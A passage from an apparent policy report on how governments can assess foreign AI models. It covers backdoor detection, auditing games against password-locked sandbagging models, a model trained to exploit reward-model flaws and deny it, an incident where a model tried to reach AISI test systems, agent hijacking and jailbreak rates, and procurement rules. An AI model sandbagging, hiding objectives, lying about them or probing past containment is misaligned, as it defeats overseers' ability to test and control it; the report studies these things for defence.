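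One of their test models quoted Voldemort to users who wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The gap between the two models exceeded its normal level by about 200 times the usual variation on prompts with the trigger, and by about four times on prompts that came close to it. For a subtler backdoor, which slanted policy advice only when the user claimed to work for the federal government, the figures were seven and four. The method produces a ranking for someone to review, so it can suggest where to look but can't establish that a model has a backdoor. It also assumes that the trusted model is clean, which may be false if both models learned from the same poisoned web pages. When Haselhorst and colleagues looked for memorised examples in one of their own backdoored models, they found only weak signs, so Microsoft's scanner might have missed that backdoor.

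Other methods monitor the model while it runs. A probe, for example, is a simple formula that turns a model's activations into a warning score. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), probes separated triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly in Anthropic's sleeper-agent models, even when the researchers set up the probes without knowing the trigger. But detecting a trigger is easier than disabling it. In the small language-switching models of *LLM Forensics* (2026), the internal features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer what circumstances would cause a known bad action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

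### Auditing games

Most of these error rates come from researchers who knew what kind of backdoor they were looking for. A buyer's situation is closer to an auditing game, in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and another searches for it without being told what it is.

Taylor, Black and colleagues ran such a game at AISI (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. The first team prepared five versions of a Llama model, two of which sandbagged on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the searchers. After 160 person-hours with prompts and probes, the searchers had caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models. Tests that only used prompts failed because the first team had trained the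 sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model. The probes did better, but the honest models' odd habits set off false alarms.

The searchers then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance, which exposed the one sandbagger they had missed. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, and the final score was two out of five. The game involved a single team of searchers, so it provides little evidence about exact error rates, but it does show that skilled people with the weights and several weeks of combined working time can do worse than chance against someone who is trying to fool them.

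Access to the weights may even help an automated tester little. *AuditBench* (2026) planted hidden behaviours in 56 models and built an AI agent to find them. Tools that examined the models' internals worked well on their own, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts, especially when other models helped it write varied prompts.

### What training data and records add

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025) described a game in which the searchers did much better. The company had trained a model to please the automated system that scores replies during training, including by exploiting 52 invented flaws in that system, such as favoring recipes that include chocolate. It had also trained the model to deny doing this. Three of four teams worked out the model's hidden objective. VentureBeat reports that these three had the model's weights and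 a sample of its training data. The fourth team, which had no access to the data, failed.

The best team needed only 90 minutes of one researcher's time. It used a tool that picks out concepts in a model's activations, but Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training documents for text about unwanted AI behaviour led to the same result. The training data seem to have mattered more than the tool. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and notes that a real model's faults may not trace back to one small set of documents.

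A hostile provider would probably remove poisoned documents from the training data it hands over. Even when the data is complete and authentic, problems can be hard to find, since 250 poisoned pages may be hidden among billions, and in the subliminal-learning experiments harmless-looking numbers carried a trait from one model to another. A buyer could repeat parts of the training and compare the results if it had records of the training order, intermediate versions of the weights and the random numbers used. Repeating all of it would cost nearly as much as training a domestic model. For most buyers, published data is useful mainly because many outsiders can search it and, after an incident, trace a problem to its source.

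### What an alarm is worth

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and the scanner catches 90. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are real.

The result depends heavily on the assumed share of backdoored models, which nobody knows:

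| Share of models with a backdoor | Alarms that are real | Backdoors among models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 1 in 90 |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 1 in 980 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 1 in 9,900 |

A ministry screening downloads from ordinary developers is probably near the bottom of the table or below it, and should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. If it has specific intelligence about one provider, the top row may fit better, and it should respond to an alarm by no longer using the model. A clean scan reduces the risk about tenfold in every row, but only if the scanner detects 90% of the backdoors that this particular adversary would plant. No published test supports that figure for a frontier model.

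The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Finding no false alarms on 13 clean models is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 21%. At that rate, fewer than one alarm in 200 in the bottom row would be real. The buyer can check an alarm from Microsoft's scanner by typing in the candidate trigger it supplies and seeing how the model responds, but can't check a high score from a probe this way.

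### The theoretical limit on detection

Better scanners may not find every backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their proofs concern classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, such as sorting loan applications into those to approve and those to reject.

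The proof for a tester who can only send inputs uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The attacker can backdoor any model by adding a signature check to it. If the fine details of an input contain a valid signature, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. To find a triggering input, the tester would have to forge a signature.

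The second proof covers a tester who has the weights and even the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. No tester with realistic computing power can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one. The proof applies to particular learning methods that build on randomly chosen features, not to the large networks behind language models. Both proofs also assume that the attacker controls the training, so they do not apply to someone who merely puts poisoned pages on the web.

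*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that such an outsider cannot achieve the same secrecy. If a model can be trained to recognise a trigger from a set of labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn to recognise the trigger too. Tests on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the theory.

However, the defender must already have examples of the trigger, which Kaneko notes usually come from adversarial testing or from investigating an incident. His result is therefore most useful after an attack, when a buyer wants to find out what else would set off the same backdoor. It also gives no protection against a provider that alters the weights or the random numbers directly. A foreign provider, or a government acting through one, can do this, and no test now available can prove to a buyer that the model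 is clean.

### Safeguards that work without detection

Several ordinary security measures limit the harm a model can do, whether or not it has a backdoor, and a buyer can apply most of them to both domestic and foreign models.

**Signed weights.** A checksum shows that a download matches a published code, but an intruder on the download site could replace both. A developer can instead sign the files with a digital key kept elsewhere. The buyer can also sign the exact version it has tested and set its servers to load nothing else. Like a checksum, a signature protects only against tampering after it is created. Microsoft recommends scanning the files for ordinary malware as well.

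A software bill of materials lists every component of a product. For an AI system, it should name the model and its exact version, the parent models, any known training data, and the surrounding software. When Booz Allen and Hirundo reported weak code from Qwen3-Coder, an agency with such a list could have immediately looked up which of its products used that model. The list depends on suppliers being honest, and many do not know or disclose what their models derive from.

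**Network isolation.** A model with no outside connection cannot send files abroad or fetch instructions. Kaneko's proof leaves out backdoors that consult an outside server because network controls are the proper defence against them. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) deals with planted behaviours that send data out through the tools a model may use, so network controls have to cover those tools as well as the machine the model runs on.

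Partial isolation can fail in unexpected ways. During a misconfigured security test, a model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's test systems. This set off an alert, and the model did no damage. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues for better detection alongside containment, and the incident supports that argument. A buyer should at least record every blocked connection, because an attempt to reach an unfamiliar address is among the clearest signs of trouble a buyer is likely to get. Isolation also does not prevent harm that leaves by legitimate routes, such as flawed code that staff copy into a public website.

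**Limited permissions.** AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that the possible harm grows with an agent's access. A model that helps with benefit claims needs to read one claimant's file at a time. It does not need the whole database, staff passwords or the power to issue payments. Irreversible actions, such as a payment, a deletion or a message to the public, can require a person's approval. This slows the work, and tired staff may approve everything without checking.

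**Independent checks of outputs** work best where checking is much easier than doing the task. Programs can test code, recalculate totals and confirm that a cited law exists. A security scanner that inspects all new code can catch many flaws without anyone having to determine whether the model introduced them deliberately. It is much harder to check a summary of 400 public submissions for omissions, or a policy brief for slant, without redoing most of the work.

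A second model from an unrelated provider can repeat the task or review the first one's answer, and a person can look at the cases where they disagree. If two models each missed a certain error once in 1,000 cases, and their failures were independent, both would miss it only once in a million. Real models are less independent because they learn from much of the same web text, and one may derive from the other. DeepSeek, for example, trained a Llama-based model on R1's answers. For a country that trusts neither the American nor the Chinese government, a model from each country makes a reasonable pair, because the two governments are unlikely to plant the same backdoor. If the material is confidential, the buyer should run both models locally to avoid exposing it to two foreign providers.

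Adam Kalai, Yael Kalai and Or Zamir formalized this idea in 2025, and *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on defending against backdoors, cites their work. Their method combines several models and gives an answer only when enough of them could plausibly have produced it. The combined system is about as safe as the safest group among them, even if nobody knows which models those are. It declines to answer when the models differ too much, and it gives no protection if they all have the same fault.

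## How a provider's values and usage terms shape the model

When an American and a Chinese model give different accounts of Taiwan's legal status, both may be answering as their providers intended, whereas different totals for the same column of figures would mean that at least one model had made a mistake someone could check. A school or ministry can find differences over Taiwan by comparing models, but that won't settle which answer to use. A government that wants to decide for itself needs to know how a provider's choices affect the answers and which of those choices it can change.

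### Four routes from the provider to the user

The provider begins by choosing the training data. A model trained on a thousand articles from one side of a dispute and ten from the other will tend to repeat the first side's account, even if nobody intended it. The provider then trains the model on preferred answers. This stage largely determines what the model refuses, its tone and how it handles disputed questions.

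The provider can add instructions and filters while the model is running. In early 2025, users of DeepSeek's own app saw answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre start to appear and then vanish as a filter removed them. Usage terms govern who may use the model and for what, regardless of what it can answer.

| Route | What the provider decides | What remains when the buyer runs the weights |
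|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which texts the model learns from, and in which languages | All of it |
| Training on preferred answers | What the model refuses and how it treats disputed questions | All of it, until someone trains the model further |
| Instructions and filters | The system prompt, and the software that blocks requests or replies | Nothing; the buyer writes its own |
| Usage terms | Which customers and purposes the contract or licence allows | The licence, which the provider can enforce only through the courts |

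A licence can restrict who may use a model even when the files are free to download. Meta's 2025 licence for Llama 4 withholds rights to the model from companies based in the European Union. Meta's usage policy also forbids military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors, and soon extended it to some allies. A defence ministry outside that group could load the same weights but would be breaking the licence. In a licensed local deployment, the contract may also keep the provider's filters in place.

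### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

The most detailed official test of a foreign model's values comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, so DeepSeek's online filters did not affect the results.

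To test whether models repeat state narratives, CAISI asked them 190 open questions about China in English and Chinese. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, though the absolute rate is less alarming than that ratio. TechRepublic reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 did so in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones.

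The gaps in security were much larger. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, and an attacker can hijack it by hiding instructions in a message or document that it reads. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* adds that V3.1 sent the phishing emails in 48% of attempts and the leading American model in none. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.

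CAISI also found that the best American model led on almost every benchmark, by more than 20% of tasks in software engineering and hacking. One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar work.

The tester, CAISI, belongs to a rival government that was open about what it wanted from the tests. Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Less than nine months later he barred every foreigner from Fable 5, so readers outside the United States may apply his warning to American models too. Politics also affected when results came out. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while the department's leaders made up their minds.

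This interest weakens some findings more than others. Anyone with the same weights can repeat the hijacking and jailbreak tests, and an error there would embarrass CAISI. The narrative test depends on CAISI's judgement of which claims count as party narratives and which of those are false. It also included no official American narratives, so it could not have detected an American model repeating one.

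### Later tests of Chinese models

CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 with an expanded set of questions, so the scores are not comparable with those from September. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. A buyer who tested only in English would have missed most of the slant. A buyer in Chile might reasonably conclude from the Spanish result that the slant hardly matters there, but the results don't show how the model would answer a buyer in Kenya who uses Swahili.

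Since then CAISI has published less about values. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covers only capability and cost. It found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. This reversed the September result and offers some reassurance that CAISI reports findings its minister may not like. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) doesn't test for state narratives either, but it shows how fast the security gap can close. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. Attacks that CAISI tailored to the model took more attempts than with other open-weight models, though fewer than with closed American ones. Poor resistance to hijacking was therefore a weakness of particular Chinese models in 2025, and buyers should not assume that the next Chinese model will share it.

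European researchers have reached similar conclusions about narratives in their own tests. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European research institute CEIAS, tested Chinese models with questions about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to party messaging in about one answer in three and DeepSeek in about one in four, sometimes without mentioning the country in the question. The topic triggered the switch regardless of the country. This matters more to most buyers than how a model answers questions about Tiananmen Square, because a ministry in Bratislava or Nairobi will ask about its own minorities far more often than about China's.

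### American models by the same standard

American models have slants too. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic asked one of the company's models questions from international opinion surveys. Its answers most resembled those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating a question into another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to the views of that language's speakers.

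Maarten Buyl and colleagues had models describe thousands of political figures and judge how favourable each description was. Their *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024) found differences between Western and Chinese models, between models from different Western companies, and between a single model's answers in English and Chinese.

Slant within American politics has had more attention. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left. A short instruction to be neutral reduced the effect. In November 2025, Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests that differed only in their political side, and scored how evenly each model treated the two. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored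 97%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic was scoring its own model alongside its rivals' and has since replaced Sonnet 4.5, but the spread in scores is a reason not to treat "American values" as one thing. Even treatment of Republicans and Democrats is also of limited use to a country with many parties in parliament.

None of these studies found an American model reciting government positions the way CAISI and CEIAS describe DeepSeek and Kimi doing. This is probably because China has a "core socialist values" rule, while American companies have mostly chosen their own values. Still, a foreign buyer has no more control over the values a company chooses than over those a ruling party imposes.

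OpenAI publishes its choices in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The version of 29 October 2026 is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains the models to stay within them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within what the developer allows. A government that builds a benefits service on an OpenAI model is a developer in this scheme, so it can make the service more cautious or more formal but cannot change OpenAI's boundaries.

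According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to exercise good judgement where their instructions don't cover a case, and the company has removed much of its detailed style guidance. This probably improves the model's answers, but it also makes the document less useful for checking the model. A tester can see immediately whether a model broke a specific rule, but needs many examples to learn how it applies "care". Under the Spec, models should also follow relevant social and professional norms, and a Thai teacher and an American teacher may disagree about what those are.

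The US government has also begun to set requirements for the values of the models it buys. A presidential order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, so it defines neutrality partly by a contested position in American politics. The order applies only to sales to federal agencies, but a provider that trains one model for all its customers may well make the same change for everyone. A school in Denmark would then use a model adjusted to suit an American administration.

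### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Usage terms caused the largest dispute so far between an AI company and a government, both of them American. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the later court opinion. He threatened that if Anthropic refused, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, or declare the company a supply-chain risk (Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War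 Supply Chain Risk Designation* describes the meeting).

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth allowed six months to switch to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). In early March Hegseth formalized the designation under two laws. Anthropic challenged both actions in court and has so far won one case and lost the other.

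Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the first designation on 27 August as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. MeriTalk reports that she found Anthropic had no backdoor access to models in national-security systems, and that its technology was "no riskier" than any other black-box model. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took this word to mean arranging or controlling something, with no bad motive required. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, thinks this reading turns ordinary licence terms into a security threat.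 The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law targeted deception and sabotage, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same treatment. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

The majority's reasoning is useful to any buyer, even if the ruling is overturned. Anthropic had argued that it could not access the Pentagon's systems to switch Claude off. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not use systems "trapped in amber". So even a government with an isolated copy depends on the provider's choices about what the next version will refuse to do.

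A domestic provider can refuse its own government, so buying from a national company does not by itself give a government control over usage terms. Unlike a foreign customer, the Pentagon could threaten to compel the provider under its own law, and it could turn to other domestic suppliers. By June it was about two-thirds of the way through moving to companies such as OpenAI and Google. A defence ministry in a country with one AI company, or none, would have had to accept the terms or do without.

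Foreign buyers should also read the two prohibitions closely. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance protected Americans. Providers write their terms with their own public and courts in mind, so those terms may protect people elsewhere less. But some citizens would be glad that a company had refused their government something. A provider's refusal can be a risk or a safeguard, depending on who is asking and for what, so a ministry should compare the terms with its plans before it signs.

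### Training the censorship out

A buyer that has the weights can try to change the model's values. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. Perplexity tested it on more than 1,000 examples and reported that the censorship was gone and the model reasoned as well as before.

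*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) found that a smaller version answered freely at full precision, but that refusals in line with the party's positions returned after quantisation, a common way to compress a model by storing its weights less precisely. The extra training had apparently suppressed the old behaviour without erasing it. A ministry that compressed the model to run on cheaper chips would have brought back some of those refusals.

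*Guided Intelligence*, by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, is more pessimistic. In the agency's tests, developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove what the Chinese Communist Party calls guidance of public opinion. This guidance works less through refusals than through what an answer stresses and leaves out. Such slanting is harder to train away because it is harder to find. A program can count refusals, but someone who knows the subject has to notice that a fluent summary left out the main event.

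In a newer, more successful experiment, a model trained on a Chinese model's outputs did not pick up its censorship. Semafor describes how CTGT, an American company, trained the new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar one unrelated to China. Models from four American companies were used to judge the answers. The DeepSeek model's answer was that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model's answer was that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

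The two findings are compatible because CTGT trained another model on DeepSeek's answers rather than repairing DeepSeek's own weights. It had designed that model for financial reasoning, where the answers would contain little politics to copy. CTGT tested only one such pairing, cannot explain the result, and sells distilled models, though none based on Chinese ones. The experiment suggests that a buyer can copy a Chinese model's skill at calculation without also copying its account of history. It is much less reassuring for someone fine-tuning Qwen to answer citizens' questions.

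The same methods can also remove refusals the buyer may want to keep, such as those about weapons or hacking. The new round of tests therefore has to cover safety as well as politics, in every language the buyer will use.

### National models and whose values they carry

Lu and colleagues argue that training from scratch lets a government control every aspect of the process, including the model's values and knowledge. The Swiss developers of Apertus, who trained their model from scratch, wrote a public charter based on Swiss constitutional values, such as neutrality, consensus-building and respect for several languages, and used it to choose preferred answers on controversial subjects.

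Only tests can show how far a model complies with its developers' charter, and CAISI's comparisons did not include Apertus. The Apertus team left out web pages whose owners had opted out of AI training. Many newspapers have opted out, so more of what the model learns about current affairs comes from sources that have not.

SEA-LION has made more progress with language and culture than with political independence. In 2024 AI Singapore, which develops SEA-LION, worked with Filipino partners to publish Kalahi, a test of cultural knowledge based on 150 everyday situations written with native speakers. Filipinos chose the most suitable response 89% of the time, and the best model did so 46% of the time. Knowing what to say at a Filipino wake is part of serving the public, but it is separate from how a model describes the South China Sea. Much of SEA-LION's treatment of such political topics comes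 from whichever base model it uses. One version, released in November 2025, is built on Alibaba's Qwen, and its developers would need to check it for the slants that CAISI and CEIAS found in other Chinese models.

Cultural fit does not require domestic training either. Lu and colleagues list a model from Cohere, a Canadian company, among those better suited to Arabic dialects and customs.

A more serious objection to national models is that they may only replace a foreign company's values with those of the ruling party at home. DeepSeek is an example, since for a Chinese school it is a domestic model, and its slant comes from domestic law. Lu and colleagues include private companies among the ways to build a national model, provided the government has enough influence over them to put national objectives first. Ministers who already put pressure on the broadcaster could influence the model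 in the same way, and far less visibly than by firing an editor.

As the objection says, domestic control does not guarantee whose values a model will reflect, but it can add accountability where the institutions for it exist. A Swiss member of parliament can question the people who wrote the charter, and a Swiss court can order a public body to disclose its system prompt. Neither can do much about a decision made in San Francisco or Hangzhou. Governments can strengthen accountability by giving the model to a university or another independent body, publishing its instructions, and letting outsiders run paired tests like Anthropic's with the names of local parties. Where courts and newspapers are not free, a foreign model may well give citizens more honest information about their own government than a domestic one would, in which case replacing it would leave them worse off.

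### Uses that depend on values

Teaching is among the most sensitive uses, particularly in history, religion and politics. Pupils are usually too young to notice when an answer leaves something out, and thousands of them may get the same omission. Teaching fractions carries hardly any of this risk. Public information services can also repeat an omission to many people. If the model answers differently in two languages, a country's majority and minority may get different accounts of the same election or protest from the same government website.

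In legal and benefits work, a provider's values can affect whether a model leans towards believing a claimant whose story has gaps or towards suspecting fraud. Parliament is supposed to settle that balance. A model trained mostly on American law may also bring in American concepts that do not apply. Refusals can also do harm. An asylum office needs summaries of testimony about torture and sexual violence, and a cautious provider's filter might block them.

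Foreign policy advice belongs in this group too. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* asked seven American, French and Chinese models about crises, alliances and intervention, and found that their preferences differed notably. CSIS later found that DeepSeek-V3 tended to recommend escalation. All of these models are now old, but a diplomat would still want to know what a current model tends to recommend.

Many other tasks, such as reading dates and amounts from invoices, transcribing meter readings, converting files or predicting when a pump will fail, leave a model little room for opinions. CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek found that a mention of Tibet was enough to change the quality of its code, even though writing code looks equally neutral. The name of a task can also be a poor guide to how much political judgement it involves. Translating a weather forecast involves almost none, but translating an asylum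 seeker's account of a protest in Xinjiang can involve a good deal, and an office may well send both to the same model.

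## What government buying rules require

An office that uses one model for both weather forecasts and asylum testimony probably chose it under a single set of buying rules, which are seldom based on what each task needs. Some governments exclude models by the country or company they come from. Others grade models on how much control the buyer would keep, regardless of who trained them. A Chinese model running on a ministry's own servers can be excluded under the first approach but rated well under the second.

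### American rules on where a model comes from

The United States has no general ban on Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the government had not put any open-weight developer on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, for copying American models. The government relies more on its power as a buyer.

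For civilian agencies, the main document is M-25-22, a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It applies to tenders from the end of September 2025. Agencies must favour AI developed and produced in the United States as far as the law allows, but the memorandum names no country or company to avoid. Much of it concerns agencies' control over their data and models. Contracts should let an agency move both to another supplier, and a supplier may not train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without consent. OMB's follow-up, M-26-04 of December 2025, carries out the presidential order on ideological neutrality and does not change the preference for American products.

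Congress went further for the Pentagon in Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The section gave the Defense Secretary 30 days to remove DeepSeek's AI from the department's systems and devices. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, covers any AI from DeepSeek, from High Flyer (the investment firm behind it), or from a company in which High Flyer holds at least 20%. It makes no exception for local hosting, so the ban covers DeepSeek's weights on a disconnected Pentagon server as well as the phone app. The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, security testing, military operations and mission-critical work.

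Contractors may not use DeepSeek's AI to perform a Pentagon contract, though they may use it for other customers. The section doesn't distinguish between American and foreign contractors, so a Korean or German arms supplier also has to keep DeepSeek out of its Pentagon work, even if its government holds its own copy of the model. This is one practical example of Woodward and Rogoyski's finding that relying on open-weight models leaves users more politically exposed than people commonly assume.

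For other Chinese developers, the Secretary only has to consider issuing guidance. He may exclude AI that he judges a national security risk if it comes from a company that is based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, is influenced by one of them, or appears on certain government lists, including the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (the 1260H list). Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) reports that the 1260H list had grown to 188 companies by June 2026, including Alibaba and Baidu, and that a ban on direct contracts with listed companies took effect at the end of that month. Alibaba denied military ties and threatened to sue.

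The contract ban does little to restrict the use of Alibaba's Qwen models, because anyone can download them without signing a contract with Alibaba. From June 2027, the Pentagon will also be barred from buying goods and services of companies on the list through other suppliers. Lawyers will then have to work out whether free model weights inside an American product count as those companies' goods or services.

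### The Senate's longer list

Section 1651 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the U.S. Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill, would extend the ban on DeepSeek to ten more developers: Baidu, Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI, 01.AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance and Xiaomi. The Secretary would also have to issue guidance on other companies, which he now only has to consider issuing, and contractors would have 90 days to comply.

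A list of names soon goes out of date. This one omits StepFun and Meituan, two Chinese companies that also publish model weights, so the Pentagon could exclude their models only after the Secretary had found a risk.

Section 1651 is not law. On 15 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee reported the bill containing it. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared that bill in mid-October with the version the full House had passed. The two chambers have to agree on one text, and section 1651 could change or be dropped before they do.

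Two other bills, both in the U.S. House of Representatives, take the same approach for the whole government. The No Adversarial AI Act (H.R. 4142) would have the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body, list foreign adversaries' AI that agencies could not buy. To get a product off the list, its owner would have to certify, with evidence, that no foreign adversary produced or developed it, and the council would have to agree. Years of clean tests or moving the model to an American server would not help. The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), from October 2026, would also exclude Chinese technology by origin. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

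Senator Tom Cotton proposed something similar in a July letter. He wants to add more Chinese models to the existing bans and forbid all federal contractors to use them. One reason he gives is that such a ban would send "an unmistakable demand signal" for American alternatives. A foreign government that copies the American list may therefore be partly copying an industrial policy meant to benefit American companies.

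### The legal meaning of "derivative model"

The 2026 act's ban on DeepSeek covers what DeepSeek developed and any successor. It is unclear whether this includes R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version of DeepSeek-R1. Section 1651 would settle this by also covering derivative models, which it defines as models whose weights, parameters or training outputs are "derived in whole or in material part from another artificial intelligence model". This includes models made by fine-tuning, quantisation, distillation, merging or any other way of adapting a model.

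The definition is very broad:

- R1 1776 would clearly fall under the ban.
- So would Western companies' models that are built on Chinese ones, such as Cursor's coding model, Harvey's legal model and Thomson Reuters' in-house model.
- So would the version of Singapore's SEA-LION that started from Qwen, although a Singaporean public programme controls it.
- A model trained from scratch would also fall under the ban if a "material part" of what it learned from was text that Qwen had written. The bill does not say how much is material.

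The definition covers every derivative, although hidden behaviours pass to only some of them. The ban would therefore include the financial model that CTGT trained on DeepSeek's answers, even though that model did not pick up DeepSeek's censorship.

Under the bill, a company that "produces or provides" a derivative of a Chinese company's model would also become a "covered artificial intelligence company". The Secretary could then exclude any of its AI that he judged a risk, including products not derived from a Chinese model. Read literally, this would apply to Thomson Reuters because of one internal model. It would also apply to an American cloud company that offered a quantised (compressed) copy of Qwen, which counts as a derivative. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this, and the Secretary would presumably not use the power in such cases, but a Pentagon supplier might still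 drop the Chinese model to be safe.

These rules are harder to enforce than to define. A fine-tuned or merged model usually has weights close enough to its parent's for an expert to spot the relationship. But a distilled model may share no weights with the model it learned from, so the buyer has to rely on what the supplier declares.

Section 1652 of the same bill would require a company to provide a machine-readable bill of materials before winning, renewing or extending a contract. This would list each model's name, version, supplier, origin, lineage and licence, as well as the origin of its training data. The company would also have to be able to deliver an updated version within 48 hours. A government could adopt this rule without banning anything, although suppliers answering honestly will often have to enter "unknown" for a model's lineage or training data.

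### DeepSeek bans in other countries

Headlines have described very different measures as bans on DeepSeek. Some remove the phone app from government devices, some protect the personal data of everyone in the country, and few clearly address the model's weights.

| | What the authorities did | App | Hosted service | Weights on the buyer's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | In February 2025 the Home Affairs department ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek "products, applications and web services" | Banned | Banned | Unclear; "products" could include them |
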